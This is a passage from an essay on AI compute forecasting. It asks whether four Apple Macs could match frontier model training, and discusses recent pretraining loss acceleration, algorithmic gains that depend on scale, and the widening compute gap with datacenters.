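Progress may have sped up recently. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used these to calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast. The data don't show how much of the speedup came from better methods and how much from more compute. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and increased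 its compute. If so, the fast pace may not last.

### Gains that need large amounts of compute

Some methods help more in larger runs. Researchers measure this by comparing how much compute an old and a new method need to reach the same loss. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example in which the new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP but by a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

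In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this effect by training small Transformers and LSTMs, the design that came before Transformers. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes longer training and larger models. In contrast, a set of later improvements to the Transformer helped by about the same factor at every size they tested.

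Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the large runs of 2023 and estimate that all the improvements since 2012 cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 per year. For small runs, the factor is under 100. Most of the gain at large scale came from switching to Transformers and better balancing model size against the amount of training text. Even the largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one M5 Ultra could do in six hours, so the extrapolation is very long.

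Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a large training run in 2023 used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which would take four M5 Ultra Macs about two years. The Macs can therefore already benefit from Transformers. Future methods, however, may help only with far more compute than a few Macs have.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this. If *T* is the training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms, a model's capability is

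min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Better algorithms help until *A* reaches *T*, after which they make no difference unless the developer also has more compute. If today's algorithms are already good enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, better ones would not help on the Macs, which have far less compute, and the threefold yearly improvement would drop out of the projection. Progress would then depend on faster chips alone, which would take the full 22 years, or 41 at the slower rate.

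Reality is probably less extreme. The same paper suggests that developers may have found methods for large runs because those were the runs they were planning. Researchers with less compute might look for different methods. The nanoGPT speedrun supports this a little, because its improvements worked about equally well for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and slightly better for the smaller ones. But some of these improvements may help only at one size.

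### The frontier will have moved

If four Macs did match Grok 4 in seven years, at the end of 2033, they would be matching a model from 2025. Datacenters can use better algorithms too, so these don't help the Macs close the gap with the models of that year. The gap in compute depends on how fast each side's hardware grows.

The training compute of the largest models has been growing at least fourfold a year. Spending on computing is still rising about as fast, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If frontier runs keep growing fourfold a year and Apple's chips improve 1.67-fold a year, the gap grows 2.4-fold a year. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 10²⁷ FLOP, the largest run after seven years would need about 73 million times as much compute as four new Macs could supply in a year.

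Shortages of power or money may slow that growth long before 2033. But even if the largest runs stayed at 10²⁷ FLOP, the Macs would need 23 years of chip improvements to catch up. Datacenters would also benefit more than the Macs from any method that works best at large scale, and the companies that own them often keep their methods secret.

A model as good as Grok 4 could still be useful in 2033, but someone who wanted one probably wouldn't need to pretrain it. If developers keep releasing open models, anyone with four Macs could download a better one and fine-tune it in an afternoon.
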